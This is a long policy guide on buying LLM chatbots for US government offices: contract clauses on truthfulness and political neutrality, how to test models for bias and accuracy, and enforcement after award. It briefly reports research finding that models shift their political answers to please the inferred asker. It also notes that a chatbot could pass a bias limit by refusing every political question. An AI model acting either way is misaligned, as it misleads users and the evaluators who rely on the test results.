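If a military office buys a chatbot under its own contract, GSA's clause doesn't apply, and the office can use the Pentagon's templates. If it orders the chatbot through a GSA contract, the clause can apply only if that contract contains it. GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. The agency planned to include the clause in a November 6 update of the Multiple Award Schedule, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

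In contracts that include it, the clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. That now includes office software with AI tools. The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors.

A military office that used only GSA's clause would probably fall short of what OMB requires, because the OMB memo requires terms on both principles in each new LLM order and GSA's final text has no duty of neutrality. The office should add neutrality terms to its order, and the Pentagon's templates can supply the wording. GSA's March draft would also have needed additions, because it lacked OMB's exception for judgments that users request or can readily find.

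Terms added to an order can conflict with the main contract, which generally prevails in federal contracting. A neutrality term shouldn't cause a conflict, because GSA's clause has no rule on neutrality. A guarantee of truthful answers is riskier, because the vendor could argue that it agreed with GSA to make reasonable efforts and that an order can't turn this into a guarantee. The office placing the order could avoid the dispute by specifying what reasonable efforts include for its purchase, such as a particular accuracy test.

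GSA's clause does help the military buyer in one respect, because it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. If a vendor's standard terms disclaim responsibility for accuracy, the duty in the clause still applies. The office should make sure its order gives its own added terms the same priority. Otherwise, the vendor may rely on the disclaimer if the neutrality test results are poor.

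### Whether a government-wide rule is coming

GSA issued the October text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole group of contracts without first completing formal rulemaking. The text remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments but has set no dates. The wording could change again and become stricter or looser.

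Even a final GSA regulation would cover other agencies only when they order through GSA, not when the Army or the Department of Energy, for example, signs its own contract. A rule for all agencies would normally go into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which GSA can't change alone. The Pentagon, GSA, NASA and OMB's procurement policy office propose changes together, as the FAR Council.

The council is making a large revision. On June 23 it published four proposed rules, which the SBA Office of Advocacy says begin to carry out a separate executive order on simplifying federal procurement. One of them would change the part on buying information technology, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026). A neutrality clause would fit naturally in that part. But the revision is meant to remove rules that no statute requires, and the two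 principles currently rest on an executive order, so the revision is only weak evidence that such a clause is coming.

Congress could supply the statute. A later president could revoke the executive order but not a law. A House bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would require every agency to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with the principles, and it names DEI as an example of a dogma. The bill would also restore two rules that GSA kept in June and dropped in October: the unqualified requirement to be truthful and the ban on deliberately building in partisan judgments.

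## Testing a model for truthfulness and neutrality

An office that writes a numerical limit into its contract, such as no more than 10 pairs in 200 that favor either party, has to test whether the model meets it. An office that relies on GSA's clause may want to run a test too. Few contracting staff have tested an LLM for political bias, but they can borrow a good deal from the methods of AI companies, universities and journalists who have.

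### How a prompt-pair test works

A tester might give a model a pair of prompts, one asking for an essay on why the Democratic Party's health care policy is better and the other for an essay on why the Republican Party's is. Neither essay can be neutral, because each prompt asks for an argument, but a reader can compare them to see whether one is longer, better supported or more persuasive. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version of this test, and the company published the questions and grading instructions for others to use.

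The tester starts by choosing topics. Anthropic used 150 topics, mostly from current US politics, and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, analysis and jokes. It weighted the resulting 1,350 pairs equally, although voters care much more about some topics than others. A military office might include national issues and add subjects its users are likely to raise, such as women in combat roles or aid to a foreign country at war.

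The tester next writes the mirrored prompts, which takes the most care when a pair concerns an issue rather than a party. "Argue for stricter gun laws" pairs better with "Argue against stricter gun laws" than with "Argue for gun rights." The last prompt names a principle rather than a policy, so the essays may differ for reasons other than bias.

The tester then sends each prompt to the model in a fresh conversation, so that one answer can't influence another, and records the model version, system prompt, settings and date. Repeating at least some of the prompts is worthwhile because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

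A grader compares the two answers using a written guide. Anthropic's test mainly measures even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. It separately records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused. Anthropic used another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. Its test of six models produced 8,100 pairs, which would have taken a person 675 hours at five minutes each. A government test of 200 pairs would take about 17 hours, so an office can use human graders, and probably two of them.

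Finally, the tester counts the even pairs, the pairs that favored each side, and the refusals. A single figure, such as 94% even, would not show whether the other 6% all favored the same party.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI used a different design in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. It scored each answer separately instead of comparing two. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five faults:

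- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist; and
- refusing a political question without good reason.

OpenAI scored its models' bias from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. These scores are hard to interpret by themselves, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

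OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics. If one in a hundred were (a guess for illustration), 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

The five versions of a question differ in what they ask for as well as in their political slant. On border policy, the charged liberal version asks why the country is paying for "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative version asks why it doesn't use the military to make the border safer. The model has to explain an existing policy in the first case and argue for a new one in the second. This difference matters less for OpenAI's method than for a paired test, but it weakens the comparison between liberal and conservative questions.

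MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, objected that OpenAI's idea of bias was too narrow. The group said it had drawn biased answers from ChatGPT with calmly worded questions, such as which party was more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. But it asked for a one-word answer to that question, which makes balance almost impossible.

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from competitors for even-handedness: Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%), Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures are mainly useful for understanding the method. A model can do well on one measure and less well on another. Grok 4, for example, treated nearly all pairs evenly but acknowledged opposing views in only 34% of its answers, compared with 46% for Opus 4.1.

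Both companies tested their own products and used their own models as graders. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall calls the two tests serious and thoughtful but objects to the self-grading. A model that picked up a political lean in training may not detect the same lean in another model's answers, and the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own products. Anthropic reduced the problem by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample and by releasing its materials. It also ranked two competitors slightly above itself, which is mildly reassuring.

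### What outside testers found

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford had ordinary Americans grade the models. They put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs and showed people anonymous answers side by side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and that both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to be biased toward Democratic views. Stanford GSB reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In a later run, from the summer of 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning.

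This method measures how answers look to readers. Perception is a large part of the problem for a government chatbot, since people who see a federal website as partisan won't trust it. But an accurate answer may look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. The questions were mostly about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The researchers also found that simply telling a model to be neutral noticeably reduced the slant people saw, particularly among Republicans. An office could try this before it rejects a product, as long as it repeats the test with the instruction in place.

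In June 2026, The Washington Post put questions from the same research to newer models. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

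The Post limited every answer to 30 words. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room for context. The companies have a point, because it is hard to present both sides of a tax debate in 30 words. Gemini usually managed it, however, so the limit doesn't explain everything. With about 30 questions, each answer also changes a model's score by roughly three percentage points. (The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

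OpenAI's model did better in a much larger test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models during Sweden's election campaign. The researchers combined 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, from analyses to social media posts, and collected just over 148,000 texts. They classified each text as neutral, positive or negative toward a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts, and the models as a group were near the middle of Swedish politics. Only Grok stood out clearly, on migration, crime and gender.

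On October 21, 2026, a design studio called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 US election races. It told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Convovo's software matched the names to candidate lists and people checked unclear answers, so the grading required little judgment.

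These results are striking, but they are better evidence that the models lean politically when a user forces a choice than that they do so in ordinary work. Staff at a military office would rarely ask a chatbot for a voting recommendation, and an official version should probably decline to give one.

### How many pairs a government test needs

Suppose an Air Force office runs 200 pairs on a staff chatbot. The graders judge 180 even, 14 favorable to one party and 6 favorable to the other. The office wants to know whether the chatbot favors one party or the 14-to-6 split is due to chance.

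A two-sided sign test sets aside the 180 even pairs and treats the other 20 as coin tosses, because a chatbot with no lean would be equally likely to favor either party each time. The chance of at least 14 heads in 20 tosses is 60,460 divided by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.058. The office would have been just as concerned by a gap in the other direction, so it doubles the figure and gets a p-value of about 0.12. A chatbot with no lean would produce a gap at least this large in about one test in nine. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance, so this result isn't enough to say that the chatbot leans.

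If the office had run 1,000 pairs and found the same rates, the count would have been 70 against 30. A chatbot with no lean would produce a gap that large only about once in 13,000 tests (p-value about 0.00008).

The smaller test doesn't show that the chatbot is neutral either. If its lopsided pairs split 70 to 30 over the long run, a test with 20 of them will reach a p-value below 0.05 only about 42% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lean, the office needs around 50 lopsided pairs, which means about 500 pairs in total. A more balanced product requires a bigger test because fewer of its pairs are lopsided. If only 4% are, the office needs about 1,250 pairs to find 50 lopsided ones.

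This chatbot would fail a contract that allows no more than 10 pairs in favor of either party, since it favored one party in 14. The office could enforce that limit without a sign test showing that the chatbot favors one party more than the other, because the limit only concerns how often it favors a party. But 14 in 200 is an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, so a vendor whose limit is 5% might reasonably ask for a second, larger test before it loses the contract.

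More pairs help only if they cover more topics. Ten pairs about gun control may all give the same result for the same reason, so 1,000 pairs on 20 topics provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would. Asking one question five times shows whether the answer is stable but adds no new topic.

Very large tests can find statistically significant gaps that few users would notice. In 10,000 pairs, for example, a split of 540 to 460 has a p-value of about 0.01, although the difference between the two sides is less than 1% of all the pairs. The contract should therefore state how large a gap matters, as well as requiring statistical significance.

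The calculation also assumes that the graders are accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed about even-handedness in 8% of the cases they both graded. That rate would mean 16 disagreements in a test of 200 pairs, nearly as many as the 20 lopsided pairs in the example. Random mistakes would mostly make the result less clear, but a grader's bias toward one party could by itself produce a gap of 14 to 6.

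### Why tests of the same company's models disagree

The Post and Chalmers reached nearly opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models. Grok looked left-leaning to the Post in June and strongly Republican to Convovo in October. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in the models, since developers release new versions every few months. But the tests also differed in ways that could explain the disagreement even if the models hadn't changed.

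#### Topics and the midpoint

A model may give balanced answers on taxes and one-sided answers on policing, so the choice of topics can determine the result of a neutrality test. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) lists other factors that earlier researchers found to affect a model's measured political lean, including question wording, news framing and local context.

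The tester also has to decide where the middle is. Support for tax-funded health care counts as left-leaning in an American test but is close to the consensus in Sweden, so the same answer could score differently in the Post's test and the Chalmers one. Even within the United States, the midpoint could be, for instance, halfway between the two parties or wherever public opinion is, which can be far from halfway. The Post noted that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. An answer with one argument on each side would be balanced if the midpoint is halfway between the parties, but somewhat left of the public. An office should choose its midpoint before it sees the results.

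#### Refusals

Convovo's percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts for the main sample of 479 races, with three attempts at each. Of GPT's 1,437 answers, 313 were refusals and 1,082 chose a Democrat. It recommended Democrats in 75% of all its answers and in 97% of those that named a major-party candidate. Grok's Republican share falls from 92% to 66% when refusals are included.

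In a follow-up, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. If refusals were counted as neutral, Grok would have appeared almost perfectly neutral in the follow-up and strongly Republican in the original test.

Another reason to count refusals separately is that a chatbot could pass any limit on favoring a party by declining every political question, but it would be of little use to a public affairs office.

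#### The grader

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how two careful graders can apply the same guide differently. The company had GPT-5 regrade answers to a sample of 250 prompts, and its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as balanced when one only remarked that the issue was complex, or when both were helpful but one was much better argued. Claude marked such pairs as unbalanced. Llama's low score of 66% therefore partly reflects Claude's stricter reading.

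In a similar test by Anthropic, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time, less often than the models did. The models' greater consistency doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since two models that learned from similar text may share the same slant. Hall reports that LLM graders often disagree with the public about which answers are biased. He also found that Republicans see more left-wing slant than Democrats do. An office that uses human graders should recruit them from both parties, hide the model's name from them, and look at where they disagree.

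#### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that one sentence about the user can change a model's measured politics. They gave six models standard political questionnaires and compared the answers with those of American survey respondents. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time.

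The researchers then opened each question by saying that the person asking was a conservative Republican. The share fell to 14–43%, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the question described the person as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. On the main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

The researchers' explanation is that the models treat a bare questionnaire as coming from a researcher who wants liberal answers. When asked to describe the likely user, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, and they predicted that this person would prefer the Democratic answer in 75% of cases. The researchers note that a model's account of its own behavior may not match what causes it. The models with the strongest initial lean also moved furthest right, but six models are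 too few to put much weight on that correlation.

The left lean under ordinary conditions is still real, as the researchers say. For a military buyer, the more useful finding is that a questionnaire may not predict the answers soldiers will get. A system prompt identifying the user as a Department of War employee might change those answers. The office could run the same pairs with no information about the user, with the deployed system prompt, and with users who say they are liberal or conservative.

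A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how well it does other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no statistically significant link between a model's position on ideological quizzes and its errors in a classification task. This is a reason to test the model on the tasks the office will give it, though it doesn't prove that no link exists.

#### The tested model and the deployed one

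Convovo reached both models through APIs, the connections that software developers use. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. It tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so its ranking doesn't compare the products on entirely equal terms.

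The tests also differ in their use of web search, which OpenAI left out of its 2025 test and Convovo switched on for its main test. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts or pages from X in 41%. A model that is balanced without search could become less balanced if it retrieves mostly partisan sources.

None of these public results can therefore replace a test of the version on GenAI.mil. The office needs to test that version with the military's own prompts and filters, and with search turned on if its staff will have access to it.

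### Testing for truthfulness and uncertainty

Accuracy tests are simpler in principle because many questions have a right answer. The tester writes questions, finds the answers in a reliable source and counts the model's correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. For a tool that summarizes documents, the grader checks each statement in the summary against the original and counts the unsupported ones.

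ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is an example of how to test a public chatbot. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested consumer models from six developers on US election rules. For each state, it used 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five that raised a disputed claim or past controversy. It assessed whether answers were clear, complete and current, how the models handled the disputed claims, what sources they cited, and whether they did worse in Spanish. A recruiting command could use most of this design, with enlistment rules in place of voting rules.

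To test whether a model acknowledges uncertainty, the office needs to mix questions that the evidence doesn't settle with questions that have clear answers. If it asked only the first kind, a model could pass by hedging every time.

An office testing a chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses could use three kinds of question. If the regulations contain the answer, the chatbot should give the rule. If two documents conflict, it should point out the conflict. If the question is about an allowance that doesn't exist, it should respond that it can find no such allowance.

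The scoring should penalize guessing. If one chatbot guesses when unsure and gets 85 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, while another gets 78 right and 2 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 20, the first has the higher accuracy score. But if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, the first scores 40 and the second 72.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With a penalty of three points, a model whose chance of being right is *p* earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is more than zero only when *p* is above 75%. An office that prefers no answer to a wrong one, for instance about a medical standard, could use a penalty of nine, which raises the threshold to 90%.

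If the model gives confidence percentages with its answers, the tester can also check its calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

Tests should measure confidence separately because a false statement does more harm when it sounds certain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a study in which people rated LLM answers to prompts chosen to provoke mistakes. In 22.8% of 386 evaluations, the raters agreed that the model often produced false or fabricated information. In 43.8%, they agreed that it presented false information confidently and misleadingly, and in 34.3%, that it omitted or invented sources. These figures are raters' impressions rather than checked error rates, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may miss a plausible mistake. An office should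 therefore have someone check the facts and use user ratings only as a supplement.

### When balance and truth conflict

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini which had harmed society more, Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler. Gemini answered that both were bad and that individuals had to decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the problem, according to Hall. A grader who looked only for balance would have passed this absurd answer because it took no side.

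Testing a model with paired prompts can penalize truthfulness if only one prompt contains a false premise. Suppose a test pairs "Explain why Joe Biden won the 2020 election" with "Explain why Donald Trump won the 2020 election". Biden won, so a truthful model will answer the first and correct the second. A grader who compares only helpfulness will conclude that the model favors Democrats. The second prompt is better paired with "Explain why Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election", because both contain a false premise that the model should correct.

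Hall proposes separating questions of fact from questions of value. He argues that a model should say when the evidence is overwhelming, and should set out the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values. This is sensible, but many political questions involve both. Economists can estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, for example, but their estimates vary, and they can't settle how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Hall acknowledges that deciding when evidence is settled is very difficult, and wants developers to explain how they do it.

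In its test, the Post asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, which made its answer the balanced one by the Post's method. Other people would think it wrong to treat conquest as one of two respectable options, and an answer that left out the UN Charter's ban on taking territory by force would also omit an important fact. A military office can expect questions like this and should agree with its graders beforehand on what a good answer contains.

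### Whether neutrality is possible

Some scholars think no model can be neutral, however well its developer trains it. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others and argues that training data, design and the setting where people use a model all bias its answers. Schaul reports a related argument, that a middle position is still a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger. An answer that gives the Democratic and Republican views equal space, for instance, leaves out the Libertarian and socialist ones. The answer might include those too, but any list has to leave out some views, and deciding which ones is a political choice.

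This argument seems right, and it is a serious objection to a contract that simply orders a model to be neutral, because no vendor could fully comply. It is a weaker objection to testing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* recommends approximating neutrality and proposes eight methods at three levels: the individual output, the AI system and the wider range of systems available to the public. For example, a model might describe several views in one answer, or people might be able to choose among models with different leanings. Having a choice of models doesn't help much when an agency gives everyone the same chatbot.

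An office can compare models even if none can be perfect. A chatbot that treats both parties' arguments alike in 98% of pairs is better for government use than one that does so in 80%. The public also agrees to some extent on what makes an answer better. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

Critics can still rightly object that the tester's choices of topics, midpoint and graders bring politics back in, so it would be misleading to describe any score as a measure of neutrality in general. An office can limit this problem by publishing those choices and having people with different views review them. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, regards neutrality as only one value among several. She worries more about whether AI answers harm vulnerable people, which a test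 of balance won't measure.

### The Pentagon's objectivity benchmarks

With a common set of tests, each military office wouldn't have to make these choices alone. The objectivity benchmarks that Hegseth ordered in January 2026, due within 90 days, by April 9, could have provided one. But the Department of War strategy didn't define objectivity or specify whether the benchmarks should measure accuracy, political balance or both.

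Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order mixed the military's legitimate technical need for accurate outputs with political positioning. He argued that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first, and he called the 90-day deadline unrealistic. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the strategy, adds that contracting officers received no method for judging whether a model meets the criterion, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking their ranks.

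Dalton's examples show that a test of party bias would contribute little to some military uses. An analyst who asks whether another country is preparing an attack needs a model that separates evidence from inference and indicates what is uncertain. A tester could use past crises whose outcomes are known, but the model's training data may include those outcomes. Collecting the model's forecasts about current events and scoring them later might be better, but it would take longer than 90 days.

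The deadline could have been realistic for office chatbots. Anthropic's questions and grading instructions had been public since November 2025, and the Pentagon could have adapted them within a few weeks. Building benchmarks for intelligence and targeting in that time would have been much harder.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any objectivity benchmarks since the order. It may have internal ones and prefer to keep the questions secret, but it could still publish the topics, the scoring method and the passing score. Vendors need at least that much to know what they are competing on.

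In early 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, published a notice seeking an "evaluation harness", software that connects to AI models and measures them against benchmarks. Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* says the harness was to support adversarial tests, tests with people involved and continuous monitoring. Such a tool could run a neutrality test after every model update, but somebody would still have to write the questions and decide what counts as a pass.

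The shortage extends beyond political questions. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the think tank CSIS found that only about 2% of benchmark studies on a widely used research site concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Chief Digital and AI Office has published detailed guidelines for testing AI, but CSIS noted that the guidelines lack an active collection of benchmarks.

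No civilian substitute is close to ready either. NIST started a program in July 2026 to test and compare AI models, but *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. A military office that wants to score vendors on objectivity will probably have to choose its own questions, so two offices could rank the same chatbots differently.

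## Enforcing the terms after award

Once a chatbot is in service, its users see far more answers than any test covers, so they will probably find most of the problems. The OMB memo requires every agency to give its LLM users a process for reporting outputs that violate the two principles, in addition to the feedback channel that the vendor must provide. An office should link the two, because a report sent only to the vendor won't reach the contracting officer, the person who can enforce the contract.

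It is unclear how much the Pentagon's templates add. Tenaglia wrote that they help staff "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, but Harper does not describe any deadline for corrections or specific remedy in the templates. Before awarding a contract, a military office should check whether it sets out what happens after a complaint and add the steps if it doesn't.

### From a complaint to a correction

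Suppose an Army command has a one-year, $4 million order for a staff chatbot. The contract allows the chatbot to favor either political party in at most 10 of 200 prompt pairs. An employee asks it to summarize the parties' positions on veterans' health care. The chatbot explains the Democratic position in that party's own words and the Republican position mostly in the words of its critics. The employee reports the answer.

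The report should include the whole conversation, the time, the model version, and whether web search was on. A screenshot of the last answer isn't enough, because the employee may have asked for a Democratic perspective three messages earlier. The version matters because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

The number of reports is a poor measure of bias because it depends on how many people use the product. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users asked one political question a month and 1% of the answers were slanted, there would be 17,000 slanted answers. If users reported one in a hundred of those, the office would receive 170 reports a month about a product that was balanced 99% of the time, while a much more biased product with few users might produce none.

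The command therefore has to test whether the problem recurs, using repeated and mirrored prompts like those in its original test. It should also run the prompts without its own system instructions. If the bias disappears, the command probably caused it and has no complaint against the vendor.

If the chatbot favors the Democratic Party in 14 pairs, the contracting officer can notify the vendor. The requiring activity shouldn't do this informally, because a vendor that changes its product at the request of an official without authority may later ask the government to pay for the change.

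Under the Energy Department's clause, the vendor must take corrective measures at no additional cost if there are "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies or "material instances of systematic bias". A single wrong answer would not normally qualify. If the government reasonably determines that the vendor has materially failed to comply, it can issue a formal notice, and the vendor must then submit and carry out an acceptable plan within a set period.

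The notice should identify the contract term, the version tested, the results and the standard a correction must meet. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, GSA's June draft required the government to disclose enough information for the contractor to fix an alleged problem, which is a sensible rule for any contract. The command can send the contractor the 14 failed pairs and keep an unseen set for the retest.

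Energy's clause doesn't set the length of the cure period, the time the vendor has to correct a problem. For factual errors, it calls for a "mutually agreed timeframe", which lets a slow vendor stall. A developer might rewrite a system prompt in a day but need weeks to retrain a model, and a reseller may have to wait for the developer. The command could require a plan within ten days and a correction within 30, and warn its users in the meantime.

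The retest should include the failed pairs, the fresh ones and some ordinary office tasks. A vendor could remove the bias by making the chatbot refuse political questions, or could overcorrect so that it favors the other party. If the new version favors each party in fewer than 10 pairs and still does its other work, the contracting officer can accept the correction in writing and name the version accepted. If it favors one party in 11 pairs, it still fails, but the contracting officer may reasonably allow more time because the vendor is clearly making progress, or may turn to the contract's remedies.

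### Which requirements are material

A material requirement is a term important enough that breaking it can affect payment or justify ending the contract. The OMB memo says agencies "should" identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The memo strongly advises this without requiring it, but an agency that ignored the advice would find the terms harder to enforce.

OMB's sentence refers to the requirements "in (a) and (b)", the parts of the appendix that list the documents agencies request from vendors. On the most natural reading, OMB wants agencies to treat a missing model card as a material failure but doesn't clearly say the same about a biased answer. Energy's clause clearly makes both the principles and the documents material. It also makes compliance a condition of the government's duty to accept and pay for the work.

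OMB links materiality to termination only when a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" after an agency identifies noncompliance. That wording doesn't cover a vendor that tries to fix the problem and fails. The Energy Department's clause does, because its remedies depend on whether the vendor has cured the problem in time.

### Withholding payment, suspending use and ending the contract

If the vendor misses the deadline, Energy's clause lets the government withhold payment on affected deliverables, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the vendor's past-performance evaluation, or use any other remedy allowed by the contract or the law, including termination. The government doesn't have to try the milder remedies first.

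Withholding payment works well when a vendor delivers separate items, such as monthly reports, but is harder to apply to a chatbot subscription. If the chatbot gives slanted answers about politics but drafts memos well, the "affected deliverable" could be the whole subscription or a small part of it. The contract could avoid a dispute over how much to withhold by stating a price reduction in advance, as long as the figure is a fair estimate of the loss and not a penalty.

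A poor past-performance evaluation costs the government nothing and may worry a vendor more than a withheld payment, because other agencies consult these evaluations when choosing contractors. It has less effect on a developer that sells through resellers, since it normally rates the company that signed the contract.

Energy lists suspension as a remedy when a vendor hasn't fixed the problem in time. Will reports that GSA's final text lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor satisfactorily addressed the performance issues. GSA's version is better for urgent cases. If a public chatbot gives recruits false information about medical standards, a command shouldn't have to leave it running for 30 days while the vendor works on it.

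The drawback is that an official can suspend a product over an answer that is merely unpopular. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues for requirements that contractors and the "relatively educated public" can understand. A suspension without stated reasons would not meet that standard. An office can keep the power to suspend a product immediately and still promise to give its reasons within, say, five days. It should also settle in advance whether the vendor gets paid during a suspension.

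#### Termination for default

A contracting officer can end a contract for default when the vendor fails to perform. Contracts for commercial products generally call this termination for cause. The government normally has to send a cure notice first, unless the problem is a late delivery. After a valid termination, it doesn't have to pay for work it hasn't accepted, and it can usually charge the vendor the extra cost of buying a substitute. If the Army command had $2 million left to spend on its chatbot and a comparable replacement cost $2.5 million, the vendor could owe $500,000.

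The government can also terminate for its own convenience, without accusing the vendor of anything. It then pays for completed work and for reasonable costs that result from stopping early. If a court or appeals board later finds that a default termination wasn't justified, it usually treats the termination as one for convenience.

Termination for default is risky when the only evidence is an answer that officials consider partisan. The government has to prove the default, and a vague promise of neutrality makes that difficult. Proof would be easier if the contract allowed, say, 10 failures and two tests each found 14. A command that has lost confidence in a chatbot but lacks such evidence will probably terminate for convenience or let the order expire.

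Terminating for cause over neutrality is even harder under GSA's final clause, because the clause doesn't require neutrality. The government would need to show that the contractor failed to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, or rely on a neutrality term in the order itself. Crowell & Moring noted that GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause. An office that orders through GSA should put a cure period in its own order if the main contract doesn't set one.

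The general rules may also change, because the FAR Council's (2026) revision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation includes part 49, which covers terminations.

### Who pays to remove the model

The 2025 executive order requires new LLM contracts to make the vendor pay the cost of decommissioning the model, or taking it out of service, if an agency terminates for the vendor's noncompliance after a reasonable period to cure. Ordinary default termination terms don't specifically mention this cost. The rule doesn't apply to terminations for convenience.

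The order doesn't define decommissioning costs. They presumably include disconnecting the model from other systems and deleting the data it holds. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says GSA's clause requires contractors to delete government data and custom work when a contract closes, including fine-tuned weights, indexes, caches and backups, and to document the deletion. It is less clear whether decommissioning includes moving staff to another product.

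GSA capped this liability at 25% of the affected order, as Will reports. For the Army command's $4 million order, the cap would be $1 million. Suppose the command spends $300,000 on exporting and deleting data, $500,000 on disconnecting the chatbot from its document systems, and $600,000 on moving staff to a replacement. If all three count as decommissioning costs, the total is $1.4 million and the government pays the $400,000 above the cap. If moving staff counts as a replacement cost instead, the total is $800,000, which is below the cap.

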